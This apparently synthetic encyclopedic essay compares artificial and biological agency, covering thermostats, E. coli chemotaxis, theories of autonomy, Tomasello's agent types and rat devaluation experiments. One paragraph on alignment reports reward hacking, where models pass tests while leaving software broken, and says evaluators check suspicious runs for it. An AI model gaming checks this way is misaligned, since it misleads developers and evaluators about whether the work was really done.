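# The evolution and development of agency, and the comparison of artificial with biological agents

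## What agents, goals and origins are

An agent is a system that acts toward goals and adjusts its behavior to circumstances. Biologists use the word for animals and sometimes for single cells or insect colonies, economists use it for people and firms that make choices, and computer scientists use it for programs that carry out tasks. One way to classify agents is by how they arose: through evolution, growing up, the joining of individuals into groups or, most recently, the training of computer models.

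The word "agent" can be applied to things as different as a thermostat, a squirrel and a language-model agent. The thermostat switches a boiler on when a room gets cold. The squirrel, finding its usual branch gone, looks for another way to the nuts. The language-model agent is a program built around a model that developers trained on text. Asked to repair a fault in some software, it opens the files, changes a line, runs the tests and, if they fail, tries a different change. All three behave as if they wanted something, but they have different origins. Engineers designed the whole thermostat, while nobody designed the squirrel. Developers chose what to train the language-model agent on but did not write out its behaviour line by line.

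### Feedback control

A thermostat set to 20 °C measures the air temperature with a sensor and subtracts the reading from the setting. If the difference exceeds a small margin, it turns the boiler on. The sensor takes new readings as the room warms, and the thermostat turns the boiler off once the difference is gone. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction works against the error. The loop has four parts: a goal, a measurement, a comparison of the two, and a correction.

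On an ordinary day, a timer that runs the boiler from six to eight each morning may keep a room just as warm as a thermostat would. If someone opens a window, the thermostat runs the boiler for longer, but the timer does not. Behaviour is goal-directed when it adjusts to changing conditions so as to reach the same outcome.

The proposal that feedback explains purpose dates from the Second World War. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, held that behaviour can reach a goal only if signals from the goal steer it at some point. A machine that is aimed at a light but takes in nothing from it while moving does not use feedback in their sense. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the idea to Wiener and Bigelow's work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. The predictor was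 not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as ones that reduce the difference between the current state and a goal.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello has since made the same loop central to a theory of animal minds. In *The Evolution of Agency*, he argues that because no organism can start life prepared for every contingency, some work as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how best to do so in the situation at hand, and monitor the result. A squirrel needs more than the thermostat's single loop, which compares one quantity and operates one switch. According to emptywheel's *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency*, a commentary on Tomasello's book, an executive tier in the squirrel's brain considers alternative actions, weighs their benefits and drawbacks, picks one, and can break it off if an obstacle turns up.

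### From moving by itself to acting on an intention

Whether a thermostat is an agent depends on which concept of agency one uses. *Concepts of agency in biology*, a summary for AI researchers of a 2023 paper by the philosopher Samir Okasha, sets out four concepts, ranging from very permissive to very strict.

On the minimal concept, an agent is anything that does something, as opposed to having something happen to it. When a rat moves its paw toward a lever, the immediate cause of the movement is inside the rat, but when a scientist moves the paw, the cause is outside. Dividing cells and beating hearts are agents by this test. A species that goes extinct is not, because extinction happens to it as its members die.

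The intentional concept, which comes from philosophy, is the strictest. Under this concept, behaviour counts as action only if the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in a suitable way. Some researchers think only humans qualify, and others include many vertebrates. Hardly anyone includes bacteria, because a bacterium swims toward oxygen without believing anything about where the oxygen is.

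In AI textbooks, an intelligent agent is anything that senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response. The simplest agents have a fixed response to each stimulus, while more elaborate ones learn, hold goals and plan ahead. Thermostats meet this definition, as does nearly every organism. Economists define a rational agent by the consistency of its choices. For example, an animal that prefers seeds to berries and berries to leaves should also prefer seeds to leaves. If all its choices are consistent in this way, an observer can assign each option a number, called its utility, so that the animal always chooses the option with the highest utility. A rational agent in this sense behaves as if it maximised utility, whatever process produces its choices. Researchers have tested rats, pigeons and insects for this kind of consistency.

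Okasha also separates two reasons for calling organisms agents. Some biologists and philosophers hold that organisms really are agents, and that this sets them apart from organs, species and other biological things. Others treat organisms as if they were agents because doing so helps to explain how evolution shaped their behaviour. Either the economists' or the philosophers' concept of an agent is enough for the as-if approach. The claim that organisms really are agents fits best with the AI textbooks' concept of an intelligent agent, but that concept also covers thermostats, so it cannot identify what is special about organisms. Okasha suspects that the concept is missing autonomy, which several theorists tie to an organism's ability to maintain itself. A language-model agent clearly meets the AI textbook definition, but it is disputed whether it meets a definition that would satisfy these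 theorists.

### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguished three strategies an observer can use to predict what a system will do. An observer taking the physical stance works from the system's material make-up and the laws of physics. One taking the design stance assumes that the system will behave as designed, as people do when they trust an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. One taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on them. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively from the intentional stance is a believer in the full sense of the word.

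Dennett's strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires seems to let in far too much. If we suppose that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett answers that the strategy adds nothing here, since everyone already knew that. The thermostat is a harder case, because the strategy does work on it a little. Dennett is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, but points out that the same control unit would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone wired it to different equipment, so nothing in it is specifically about heat. As a system gains more senses and more ways of acting, it becomes harder to move it to another job without reorganising its insides, and the case for saying that its beliefs are about something definite grows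 stronger.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* draws the line by a different test, based on whether describing something as wanting unifies facts that a mechanical account leaves separate. Describing a thermostat this way unifies nothing, since a single mechanism already explains every occasion on which the switch closes. But an animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases, while "it wants food" does. This test seems the more useful of the two for comparing agents, because its reason for crediting the squirrel with a goal does not depend on how clever the observer is.

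### Where the goals of living things come from

A squirrel's goals have both an evolutionary and a developmental history. Phylogeny is the history of descent that connects species or other lineages, and ontogeny is the development of one individual from its beginning to maturity. Squirrels bury nuts mostly because of phylogeny, while how fast a particular squirrel opens a hazelnut depends a good deal on its own practice.

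Natural selection works on the longer of these timescales. Individuals differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some of those differences help individuals leave more offspring. If winters are hard and the tendency to hoard is heritable, later generations of squirrels will be better hoarders. This process doesn't require foresight or anyone to set a target.

Offspring are not the whole of the count, because relatives carry copies of the same genes. Inclusive fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting its effects on relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in the 1960s when selection favours an act that costs the actor something and helps a relative:

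*r* × *b* > *c*

In Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*, *c* is the number of expected offspring the actor loses, *b* is the number its relative gains, and *r* is their relatedness, which is one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins. To take invented figures, suppose a ground squirrel's alarm call lowers its own expected offspring by 0.1, because the call attracts the hawk, and raises a full sister's by 0.3. Then *rb* is 0.15, which is more than 0.1, so selection favours calling. If the only listener is a first cousin, *rb* is less than 0.04 and selection favours silence. Inclusive fitness explains why the squirrel calls, but the squirrel need not know any of this and may have no goal beyond raising the alarm.

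Descent also matters when biologists compare species. A bat's arm and a human arm have the same bones in the same order: one in the upper arm, two in the forearm, then those of the wrist and fingers. Both species inherited this pattern from a common ancestor, and biologists call this kind of likeness homology. A bat's wing and an insect's wing both beat the air, but the last common ancestor of bats and insects had no wings. The bat's wing is skin stretched over long finger bones, and the insect's is an outgrowth of the body wall. Their likeness arose separately, and biologists call this kind analogy. Some structures show both kinds. Bat and bird wings, for example, are homologous as forelimbs but analogous as wings.

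The distinction determines how much we can learn about one case from another. An anatomist who knows the human arm can predict which bones a bat's wing contains. Someone who knows only insect wings can say what any wing needs for flight, such as enough area to carry the weight, but very little about what a bat's wing is made of.

### How developers make a language-model agent

A language model starts as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed it an enormous amount of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program looks up the token that did come next and computes a loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave that token. A probability of 0.5 yields a loss of about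 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 yields about 4.6. The program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The average loss is the training objective, the quantity that a learning algorithm adjusts a model to increase or (as here) reduce. Developers don't program in rules of grammar. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe the learning algorithm as fairly generic and say the model gets what it has from exposure to data.

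Pretraining teaches a model to continue text rather than to answer questions or finish jobs. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. They also use reinforcement learning, in which they give the model tasks, score the results, and make whatever it did on high-scoring attempts more likely. This method is easiest to apply where a computer can check the outcome, such as whether a program passes its tests.

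The trained model still only turns a prompt into a response. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, calls it stateless, meaning that by itself it keeps nothing from one exchange to the next. To make it an agent, developers put it inside a second program, often called a scaffold, that supplies tools, memory and a loop. The scaffold gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model names a tool and the input for it. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to a running record, and returns the record to the model, which then chooses the next step. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or a limit is reached. The model's parameters normally don't change during this process.

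A language-model agent resembles a thermostat, but Foster identifies a difference by comparing it with a Kubernetes operator, an older kind of software that keeps a group of computers in a desired state. When the operator detects a gap between the actual and desired states, it applies corrective steps that its developer wrote in advance, much as a thermostat does. A language-model agent composes its course of action after it receives the goal. As Chai and Railton point out, the goal still comes mostly from outside, such as from a passenger who names a destination or an engineer who specifies a task, whereas animals form and revise their own goals.

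Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers, users or society intend. This is difficult because training optimizes a score, and a system can score well without doing what was intended. For example, developers who want working software may reward a model for passing tests, and the model may learn to pass them while leaving the software broken. Such "reward hacks" are common enough to affect routine measurement. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluation group has people check suspicious runs for them before it publishes a model's results.

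### What these agents can do in late 2026

METR rates agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the time horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The 12-hour estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the set.

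METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress on some capabilities is still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models do worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

Figures from inside an AI company show the same unevenness on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. A later instalment reports that the agents' success rate without human intervention rose between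 March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

A language-model agent can pursue a goal for hours and work around obstacles, as a squirrel can, but it did not inherit this ability from an ancestor they share. Do agents fall into kinds according to their origin, so that knowing how an agent arose tells you what kind it is? If so, do agents that people train belong to one of those kinds?

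## Agency in bacteria and other simple organisms

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*) lives in the human gut. It is a single cell about two thousandths of a millimetre long, with no nerves, yet it reliably finds food. Biologists understand how it does this in more detail than almost any other behaviour, so *E. coli* is a good test case for the dispute over whether agency began with the first cells or only with animals that have brains.

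### How *E. coli* finds food

An *E. coli* cell swims with six to eight flagella, stiff corkscrew-shaped filaments that each have a rotary motor at the base. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the flagella form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight "run". When they turn clockwise, the bundle flies apart and the cell "tumbles" until it points in a new direction. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, an average run lasts about 1 second and covers 35 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), and an average tumble lasts about 0.1 seconds. The cell can't control which way it points after a tumble. It can't hold a straight course during a run either, because water molecules jostle it and can turn it by as much as 90° in ten seconds.

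So the cell cannot steer toward food. It is also too small to compare nutrient concentrations at its front and back. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* recounts how Howard Berg and others showed that it instead compares concentrations over time as it swims. If the concentration of an attractant has been rising, the cell delays its next tumble, so it travels further toward the attractant than away from it. Biologists call this movement in response to chemicals chemotaxis.

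A short chain of proteins carries out the comparison. An enzyme called CheA is attached to the inner ends of receptors in the cell's membrane. CheA adds phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY, which then drifts to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise. The cell tumbles more when more of its CheY carries phosphate. When an attractant molecule binds to a receptor, the receptor changes shape and CheA becomes less active, so less CheY carries phosphate and the run continues.

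With only this chain, a cell in a uniformly rich broth would keep running whichever way it faced. A slower reaction prevents that. The enzyme CheR adds small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, and the enzyme CheB removes them. Extra methyl groups make CheA more active, so they gradually cancel the effect of the attractant. If the concentration stays constant, tumbling returns to its usual rate. The number of methyl groups lags a few seconds behind the concentration, so CheA's activity depends on the difference between the present and recent concentrations. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* calls this lag the cell's short-term memory. *An Agent-Based Model of Signal Transduction in Bacterial Chemotaxis* reports that the system responds when the share of receptors with a bound molecule changes by only about one part in a thousand.

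A small calculation shows how longer runs in one direction add up. Suppose a cell can move only along a line, with more food to the right, and each tumble leaves it equally likely to face either way. It swims at 35 micrometres per second. Runs to the left last 1.0 second on average, and runs to the right last 1.4 seconds (an invented figure) because the rising concentration delays tumbles. One average run each way, with a tumble after each, takes 2.6 seconds and leaves the cell 49 − 35 = 14 micrometres further right. Its average speed toward the food is therefore

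35 × (1.4 − 1.0) / (1.4 + 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 5.4 micrometres per second,

or about 15% of its swimming speed. Individual runs vary a great deal. If their lengths follow an exponential distribution, as they do in real cells, then after 20 runs the average cell has advanced 140 micrometres, but the standard deviation is about 270, so many cells are further from the food than when they started. After ten minutes the average advance is about 3.2 millimetres and the standard deviation about 1.3, and fewer than one cell in a hundred has lost ground.

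Nothing in the cell represents where the food is. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde point out in *Defining Agency* (2009) that a gradient an observer sees in space is, for the bacterium, only a series of changes in one quantity. The cell has no access to its own movement through space.

### Three conditions for agency

The bacterium's feedback loop is much like a thermostat's. Barandiaran and colleagues think the bacterium is an agent and the thermostat is not, because the two loops belong to different kinds of system. They start from an ordinary description of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. From this they derive three conditions, and hold that anything meeting all three is an agent.

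A system is an individual if it marks the boundary between itself and its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them that way. If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end, so some things must be individuals without being picked out by an observer.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of its own activity. This is harder to define than it looks. Supplying the energy can't be the test, because a gliding bird uses the wind's energy and yet gliding is something the bird does. Statistical influence doesn't work well either, since a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move through the air in almost the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on the ability to change the terms of the interaction. In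 slightly simplified notation, with *S* for the state of the agent, *E* for the state of the environment and *Q* for the conditions under which they interact:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), where *p* is one of the conditions in *Q*

The equations for *S* and *E* mirror each other because each side affects the other. The equation for Δ*p* breaks this symmetry because the agent changes one of the conditions at certain times, which the environment typically doesn't do. By leaping, for example, the diver goes from standing on rock to free fall.

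Normativity means that the activity can succeed or fail by a norm that the system itself generates. The tremors of Parkinson's disease start in the patient's own body, but they aren't actions, because they don't serve any norm of the patient's. A planet's motion isn't normative either, because the planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. Conversely, when a mother cat warms her kitten, the warming satisfies the kitten's own need, but the mother is the one acting.

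### Organisational closure

A norm belongs to the cell only if it comes from the way the cell works and not from a biologist's opinion about what is good for it. The usual account bases such norms on organisational closure, which means that a system's parts produce and maintain one another. In a cell, enzymes speed up reactions that would otherwise hardly happen, and those reactions supply the materials and energy for building new enzymes. The membrane keeps the enzymes and their products together, and enzymes make the molecules of the membrane. All these parts decay, and none would last long without the others. "Closure" refers only to this mutual dependence, since the cell still has to take in food and energy from outside.

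In *A Matter of Time* (2026), López-Díaz and Gershenson require that the processes in a closed system also produce the constraints that channel them. An enzyme is such a constraint, because it directs a reaction without being used up. It acts quickly and wears out slowly, and the cell has to replace it before it fails. Many circular processes lack this kind of closure. For example, nothing in a thermostat's feedback loop makes a new sensor.

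The argument from closure to norms relies on the fact that a cell's parts keep breaking down, so the cell exists only as long as it keeps doing certain things. Some conditions let it continue and others end it, so a hole in the membrane is bad for the cell whether or not anyone observes it. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that the cell ought to do certain things for the sake of its own existence. They define an agent as a self-sustaining network of this kind, which they call an autonomous organisation, that adjusts its interactions with the environment in ways that help to sustain it. The network need not be chemical, and patterns of brain activity or social habits might also qualify, so being alive is enough for agency but not strictly necessary. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) extends the account from self-maintaining protocells, which are simpler forerunners of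 the cell, to human autonomy.

A candle flame also goes out if its surroundings can't sustain it, so mortality can't be enough to make something an agent. The table applies the three conditions to a flame and three other systems.

| System | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Partly: its heat keeps it burning, but a candlemaker supplied the wick and wax | No: it does nothing different when fuel runs short | Weak at most: it can go out, but does not act to prevent this |
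| Hurricane | Partly: condensing vapour drives winds that draw up more vapour | No: the surrounding winds carry it over warm and cold water alike | Weak at most, for the same reason as the flame |
| Thermostat | No: a factory makes its parts and people repair them | Partly: it switches the boiler on and off | No: the owner chooses the temperature, and the device lasts as long at one setting as at another |
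| Bacterium | Yes: it builds its own parts and boundary | Yes: it changes how often it tumbles | Yes: finding food helps to keep it alive |

The flame comes closest to qualifying as an agent. Its heat melts and vaporises wax, the vapour burns, and the burning produces more heat. Each process depends on another and makes another possible, which meets nearly all of the 2009 definition's requirements for an autonomous system. The flame is ruled out because it never varies its behaviour to keep burning. A thermostat does vary its behaviour, but its survival doesn't depend on the result. Critics of AI agency make the same point about computer programs.

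*Defining Agency* gives the example of a bacterium whose metabolism influences its swimming, but a footnote excludes any subsystem that regulates by a fixed rule, whatever the state of the rest of the agent. The best-known pathway controlling swimming in *E. coli* comes close to being such a subsystem, because it responds when an attractant binds to a receptor, whether or not the cell can digest the molecule. *E. coli* also has a less abundant receptor, Aer, which responds to the state of the cell's energy metabolism. The whole cell therefore meets the normativity condition more clearly than the best-known pathway does on its own.

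### Closure without agency

A cell that rebuilt itself but could not sense anything would have closure and still not be much of an agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson use cases like this to separate properties that other theories run together. They begin with a diagram of a system that makes its own parts, assembles them, senses outside signals and responds. Then they delete relations from the diagram and ask which abilities disappear. Without sensing and response, the system can still maintain itself, but it can no longer adjust its dealings with its surroundings. They distinguish four properties:

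- Autonomy is the ability of a system to regenerate the constraints that make it up, while taking in matter from outside.
- Goal-directedness is a bias toward keeping itself viable, that is, away from breakdown or death.
- Agency requires the system to adjust its relation to the environment in anticipation of what may happen.
- Open-endedness is the ability to create new ways of sensing and acting, and even new norms.

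Here, a system anticipates if traces of the past prepare it for what is likely to come, even if it makes no forecast. *E. coli* seems to do this to a very small degree. It prolongs a run because the concentration rose over the last few seconds, which helps only if the concentration keeps rising.

López-Díaz and Gershenson describe the order among their diagrams as "a structural partial order, rather than an evolutionary ladder". In a partial order, some pairs cannot be ranked. A system with closure and sensing ranks above one with closure alone, because it has everything the simpler system has plus sensing. But a chemical system with a kind of memory and no closure cannot be ranked against one with closure and no memory. The order also does not show which systems came earlier, since lineages can lose abilities or come to depend on others for them. A virus, for example, cannot rebuild itself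 alone, though inside a host cell it takes part in processes that look like those of an agent.

This scheme improves on the 2009 account by making clear what sensing adds to self-maintenance. But it groups that account, somewhat unfairly, with theories that equate agency with robust self-stabilisation, even though Barandiaran and colleagues already required the system to generate its own norms. The measurements López-Díaz and Gershenson propose for distinguishing the four properties are still provisional.

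### Does agency explain anything?

Biologists explained chemotaxis in *E. coli* without a theory of agency, and DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, argue that the rest of biology does not need one either. They reject the claim that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity which neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They argue that there are only two kinds of goal-directedness. The first is adaptation, as when bacteria swim toward food because ancestors that did so left more descendants. The second depends on mental representations of goals, which only some animals have. In their view, yeast, ferns and mammals share no further property that biologists need the word "agency" to describe.

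DiFrisco and Gawne also argue that explanations in terms of agency are circular. An observer who says a wound healed because the organism was pursuing the goal of healing has inferred the goal from the result. The explanation does not predict when healing will fail. A reliable tendency toward some end state does not show that the state is a goal, since multicellular organisms tend reliably toward death. They also reject the idea that "the organism as a whole" causes its behaviour, because an experimenter cannot alter a whole cell without altering some part of it.

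When glucose is scarce and lactose is present, *E. coli* switches on a cluster of genes for digesting lactose. Some writers call this a decision, but DiFrisco and Gawne prefer to describe it as a system with two stable states, which connects it to models researchers can test. Some non-living chemical reactions also switch between stable states, so anyone who counts switching as agency has to explain why those reactions aren't agents.

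Chemotaxis supports DiFrisco and Gawne's view of how such behaviour should be explained. *Identification of the governing equation of stimulus-response data for run-and-tumble dynamics* reports that the most detailed models of the cell's internal chemistry use up to 158 differential equations, while one or two are often enough for the signalling that mainly governs movement. A modeller who added a term for "agency" to these equations would have nothing to measure for it. But DiFrisco and Gawne treat theories of self-maintaining cells as a separate case, objecting only that the word is unnecessary, because these theories define agency by processes that biologists can already explain.

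The science writer Philip Ball accepts most of this biology but denies that it counts against agency. In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, he calls the critique a category error because it treats agency as a rival to mechanistic explanation. Ball argues that mechanisms produce agency and that biologists should explain it by finding those mechanisms. Photosynthesis consists of molecular events such as light absorption and electron transfer, but the word is still useful. Natural selection gave organisms goals, just as it gave them eyes, but explaining how eyes work still requires optics. Likewise, knowing that foxes evolved to chase hares does not tell us whether a well-fed fox with cubs nearby will chase a particular hare.

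Ball is right that an evolutionary explanation leaves these questions open, but DiFrisco and Gawne don't deny this. They assign the questions to the study of mechanisms, where Ball would also look for answers. The comparison with photosynthesis also assumes that biologists can recognise agency as reliably as they recognise photosynthesis, and one of Ball's examples casts doubt on this. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, cannot swim and only drift until they bump into a bacterium, yet Ball says that a phage pursues its target with a goal just as a fox pursues a hare. A white blood cell crawling after a bacterium would have been a much better example.

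The two sides disagree less than they seem to about the charge that there is no research programme. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), Ball concedes that there is not yet a proper theory of agency that could support one. The researcher Henry Potter suggests developing measures of different dimensions of agency. The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work DiFrisco and Gawne criticise, replies in the same essay that they misunderstood it. She says that her concept refers only to physical processes and makes a testable claim.

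### Two ways to make agency scientific

In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, the philosopher Fermín Fulda sets two requirements for a scientific account of agency. The account must specify which physical conditions make something an agent, without using words like "goal". It must also show that goals explain something that a list of causes leaves out.

Theories based on organisational closure, including that of Barandiaran and colleagues, do specify physical conditions. Fulda objects that they identify a system's goals with what it needs to continue existing. An animal that fails to catch an insect has failed to achieve a goal, but it doesn't die as a result. There may also be several ways to survive, so no particular action may be necessary.

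The philosopher Denis Walsh's ecological theory starts from behaviour instead. It defines a goal as an outcome that a system reliably reaches by drawing on a repertoire of responses, according to what its surroundings offer or obstruct. What they offer depends partly on the organism, since glucose is food only for an organism that can digest it. Saying that a bacterium swims up a gradient to get glucose implies that it would have swum differently had the glucose been elsewhere. Fulda thinks that goals, understood this way, really do explain behaviour. But the theory doesn't specify what an agent must be made of, and it defines goals, repertoires and opportunities in terms of one another, so it doesn't sharply distinguish agents from other systems.

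Fulda proposes combining the two theories, by analogy with how physicists study viscosity. Physicists identify viscosity by how a fluid flows, and both honey and water have it despite their different molecules. They explain separately how the molecules produce it. Biologists could likewise identify agents by their behaviour and then use organisational closure to explain how cells produce that behaviour.

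Much work remains, because agency so far has no unit and no predictive equations, whereas viscosity has a unit and engineers use it in equations that predict flow. Fulda also says that if one pathway had failed, the bacterium would have recruited an alternative from its repertoire. This is doubtful, because the cell copes much less well with damage to its own signalling machinery than with changes in its surroundings. An *E. coli* cell without CheY, for example, cannot produce the normal tumbling signal, so it swims on smoothly and loses its ability to follow gradients.

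Bourrat and Barron (2026) use the idea more modestly in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*. They ask whether an entity could maintain itself and reproduce if moved to a random place in its normal environment. A free-living bacterium could, but a heart or a gene could not. An entity that passes this test is a candidate for having goals, in a weak sense that physics and chemistry could in principle fully explain. Describing it in terms of goals is then a shorthand and a source of hypotheses, but it can also mislead. For example, biologists once thought the role of worker bees was to serve the queen, which obscured how much the workers control her.

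Receptors, CheY and methyl groups explain how *E. coli* finds glucose, and natural selection explains why it has them, without any appeal to agency. But the bacterium rebuilds itself, while a thermostat needs people to build and repair it. Experimenters can check for this physical difference, which separates the two even though their feedback loops are similar. Whether to call the difference agency or simply life is partly a choice of words. Either way, the bacterium is a very limited agent. It responds to what its receptors are touching now and what they touched a few seconds ago, and it cannot compare two courses of action before trying one.

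## Kinds of agency from early vertebrates to humans

Unlike a bacterium, a squirrel can probably compare two courses of action before trying one. In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), Tomasello tries to explain how the ancestors of humans acquired this ability and others that build on it.

Tomasello classifies agents by how much control an individual has over its own behaviour, not by how complex the behaviour is. In *Die Evolution des Handelns*, the German edition of *The Evolution of Agency*, Tomasello (2024) grants that an ant's hill and a spider's web are at least as complex as anything a primate produces. But he thinks ants and spiders make only a few narrow decisions, because their inherited biology settles most of what they do. Other animals have to decide more for themselves because, as he told the physicist Sean Carroll in an interview, evolution cannot fix in advance where their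 watering hole will be.

The book describes four types of agent. Each keeps the control system of the type before it and adds something.

| Type of agent | Where it first appeared | Living model | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Early vertebrates | Lizards | Whether to do something now |
| Intentional | Early mammals | Squirrels and rats | Which of several possible actions to take |
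| Rational, or metacognitive | Early great apes | Chimpanzees | Whether an earlier decision still looks right |
| Socially normative | Early humans | Children and adults | What "we" should do, and what each partner owes the others |

*Agency and Cognitive Development* traces similar stages in childhood. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, Tomasello (2025) recommends the sequence to people who want AI models to be more human-like.

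### Why *C. elegans* does not qualify

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and eats bacteria in decaying organic matter. Biologists have mapped all 302 of its neurons and their connections. emptywheel's *Free Will, Agency, And Evolution* explains why Tomasello calls this worm an "animate actor" and not an agent. It moves on when it finds no food and moves away from noxious substances, but in his view each response follows mechanically from a stimulus. For him, an agent pursues its goal flexibly even in unfamiliar situations, which requires being able to act or hold back as the situation unfolds.

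The case against the worm's agency is not very strong. It rests partly on how hard it is to imagine so few neurons holding a goal, yet Tomasello's own model of goal pursuit is the thermostat, which has no neurons. *C. elegans* can also learn, for example to avoid the smell of bacteria that have made it ill. Tomasello could reply that learning is irrelevant, since he distinguishes whether an animal learned a behaviour from whether it controls it. On that view, only experiments with unfamiliar situations can settle the worm's status, and the number of neurons does not matter much.

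He is unsure where agency begins. He told Carroll that organisms without a nervous system, such as bacteria, probably have no goals, but said he was "just speculating" and felt confident only about vertebrates.

### Lizards and squirrels

Most lizards eat insects, which move unpredictably. A lizard has to pick out one insect, chase it and try again if it misses, all while watching for predators. Tomasello (2024) argues in *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation* that a single tier of control is enough for this. With it, the lizard makes "go/no-go" decisions, each about whether to carry out one particular action. It can freeze and drop whatever it is doing, but it cannot weigh two actions and suppress the worse one. emptywheel describes a video of a frilled lizard that spots a python while chewing an insect, stops eating, spreads its frill and then runs up a tree.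 On Tomasello's account, the lizard makes these decisions one after another and never compares fleeing with staying.

Early mammals had to compete with other animals pursuing their own goals, and according to pekrau's summary of the book, this competition made planning worthwhile. Mammals added the executive tier, which lets them compare actions before they move. Tomasello's example is a squirrel that sees a nut on a lower branch. It could jump, or go back to the trunk and climb down. It looks at the nut, then at the trunk, then at the nut again before setting off.

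Rats do something similar at a fork in a maze, where they often stop and look down one arm and then the other. The psychologist Edward Tolman called this "vicarious trial and error". Adam Johnson and David Redish (2007) recorded from rats' place cells, neurons that each become active when the rat is in a particular spot. During pauses at the fork, cells for places ahead of the rat became active in sequence, along one arm and then along the other, as if the rat were trying out both routes.

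### Outcome devaluation

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press it because it expects and wants the food, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing automatically. Learning theorists call the first a goal-directed action and the second a habit. According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, the animal has the goal in memory only when it performs a goal-directed action.

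In the 1980s the psychologists Adams and Dickinson used outcome devaluation to distinguish goal-directed actions from habits. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes the most common version. After a rat has learned to press a lever for food, the experimenters give it the same food followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill and puts it off that food. They then count its presses on the lever without delivering any food, so that it cannot learn directly that pressing now produces something unpleasant. If the rat presses less, it must be combining two things it learned separately: that pressing produces this food, and that the food is no longer worth having. If it keeps pressing as before, it is acting out of habit.

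Later experiments often use fullness instead of illness. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats learned to press two levers, each for a different food. The researchers let them eat their fill of one food and then gave them five minutes with both levers and no food. The rats pressed less on the lever that had produced the food they had just eaten (*F*(1,27) = 26.33, *p* < 0.001), and earlier exposure to cocaine made no detectable difference. General fullness can't explain such results. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, each mouse took the test twice, once after 45 minutes with the flavour of liquid food it had earned by pressing and once after as long with a different flavour. The mice consumed similar amounts both times, but those with little training pressed less after the flavour they had earned.

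Practice can turn an action into a habit, but the process is less simple than textbooks suggest. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports that rats adjusted their lever pressing when the reward was devalued after 16 training sessions, but not after 2, 8 or 31. The rats with only 2 or 8 sessions also pressed an unfamiliar lever about as readily as the one they had trained on, so they seem to have had a general tendency to press and not yet a habit tied to one lever.

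A rat may therefore press a lever to get the food at one point in its training and automatically at another. Tomasello's types describe the most complex agency a kind of animal is capable of, and much of its behavior may require only a simpler kind. The term "goal-directed" also has a stricter meaning in this research than in his typology, where a lizard counts as a goal-directed agent without having to pass a devaluation test.

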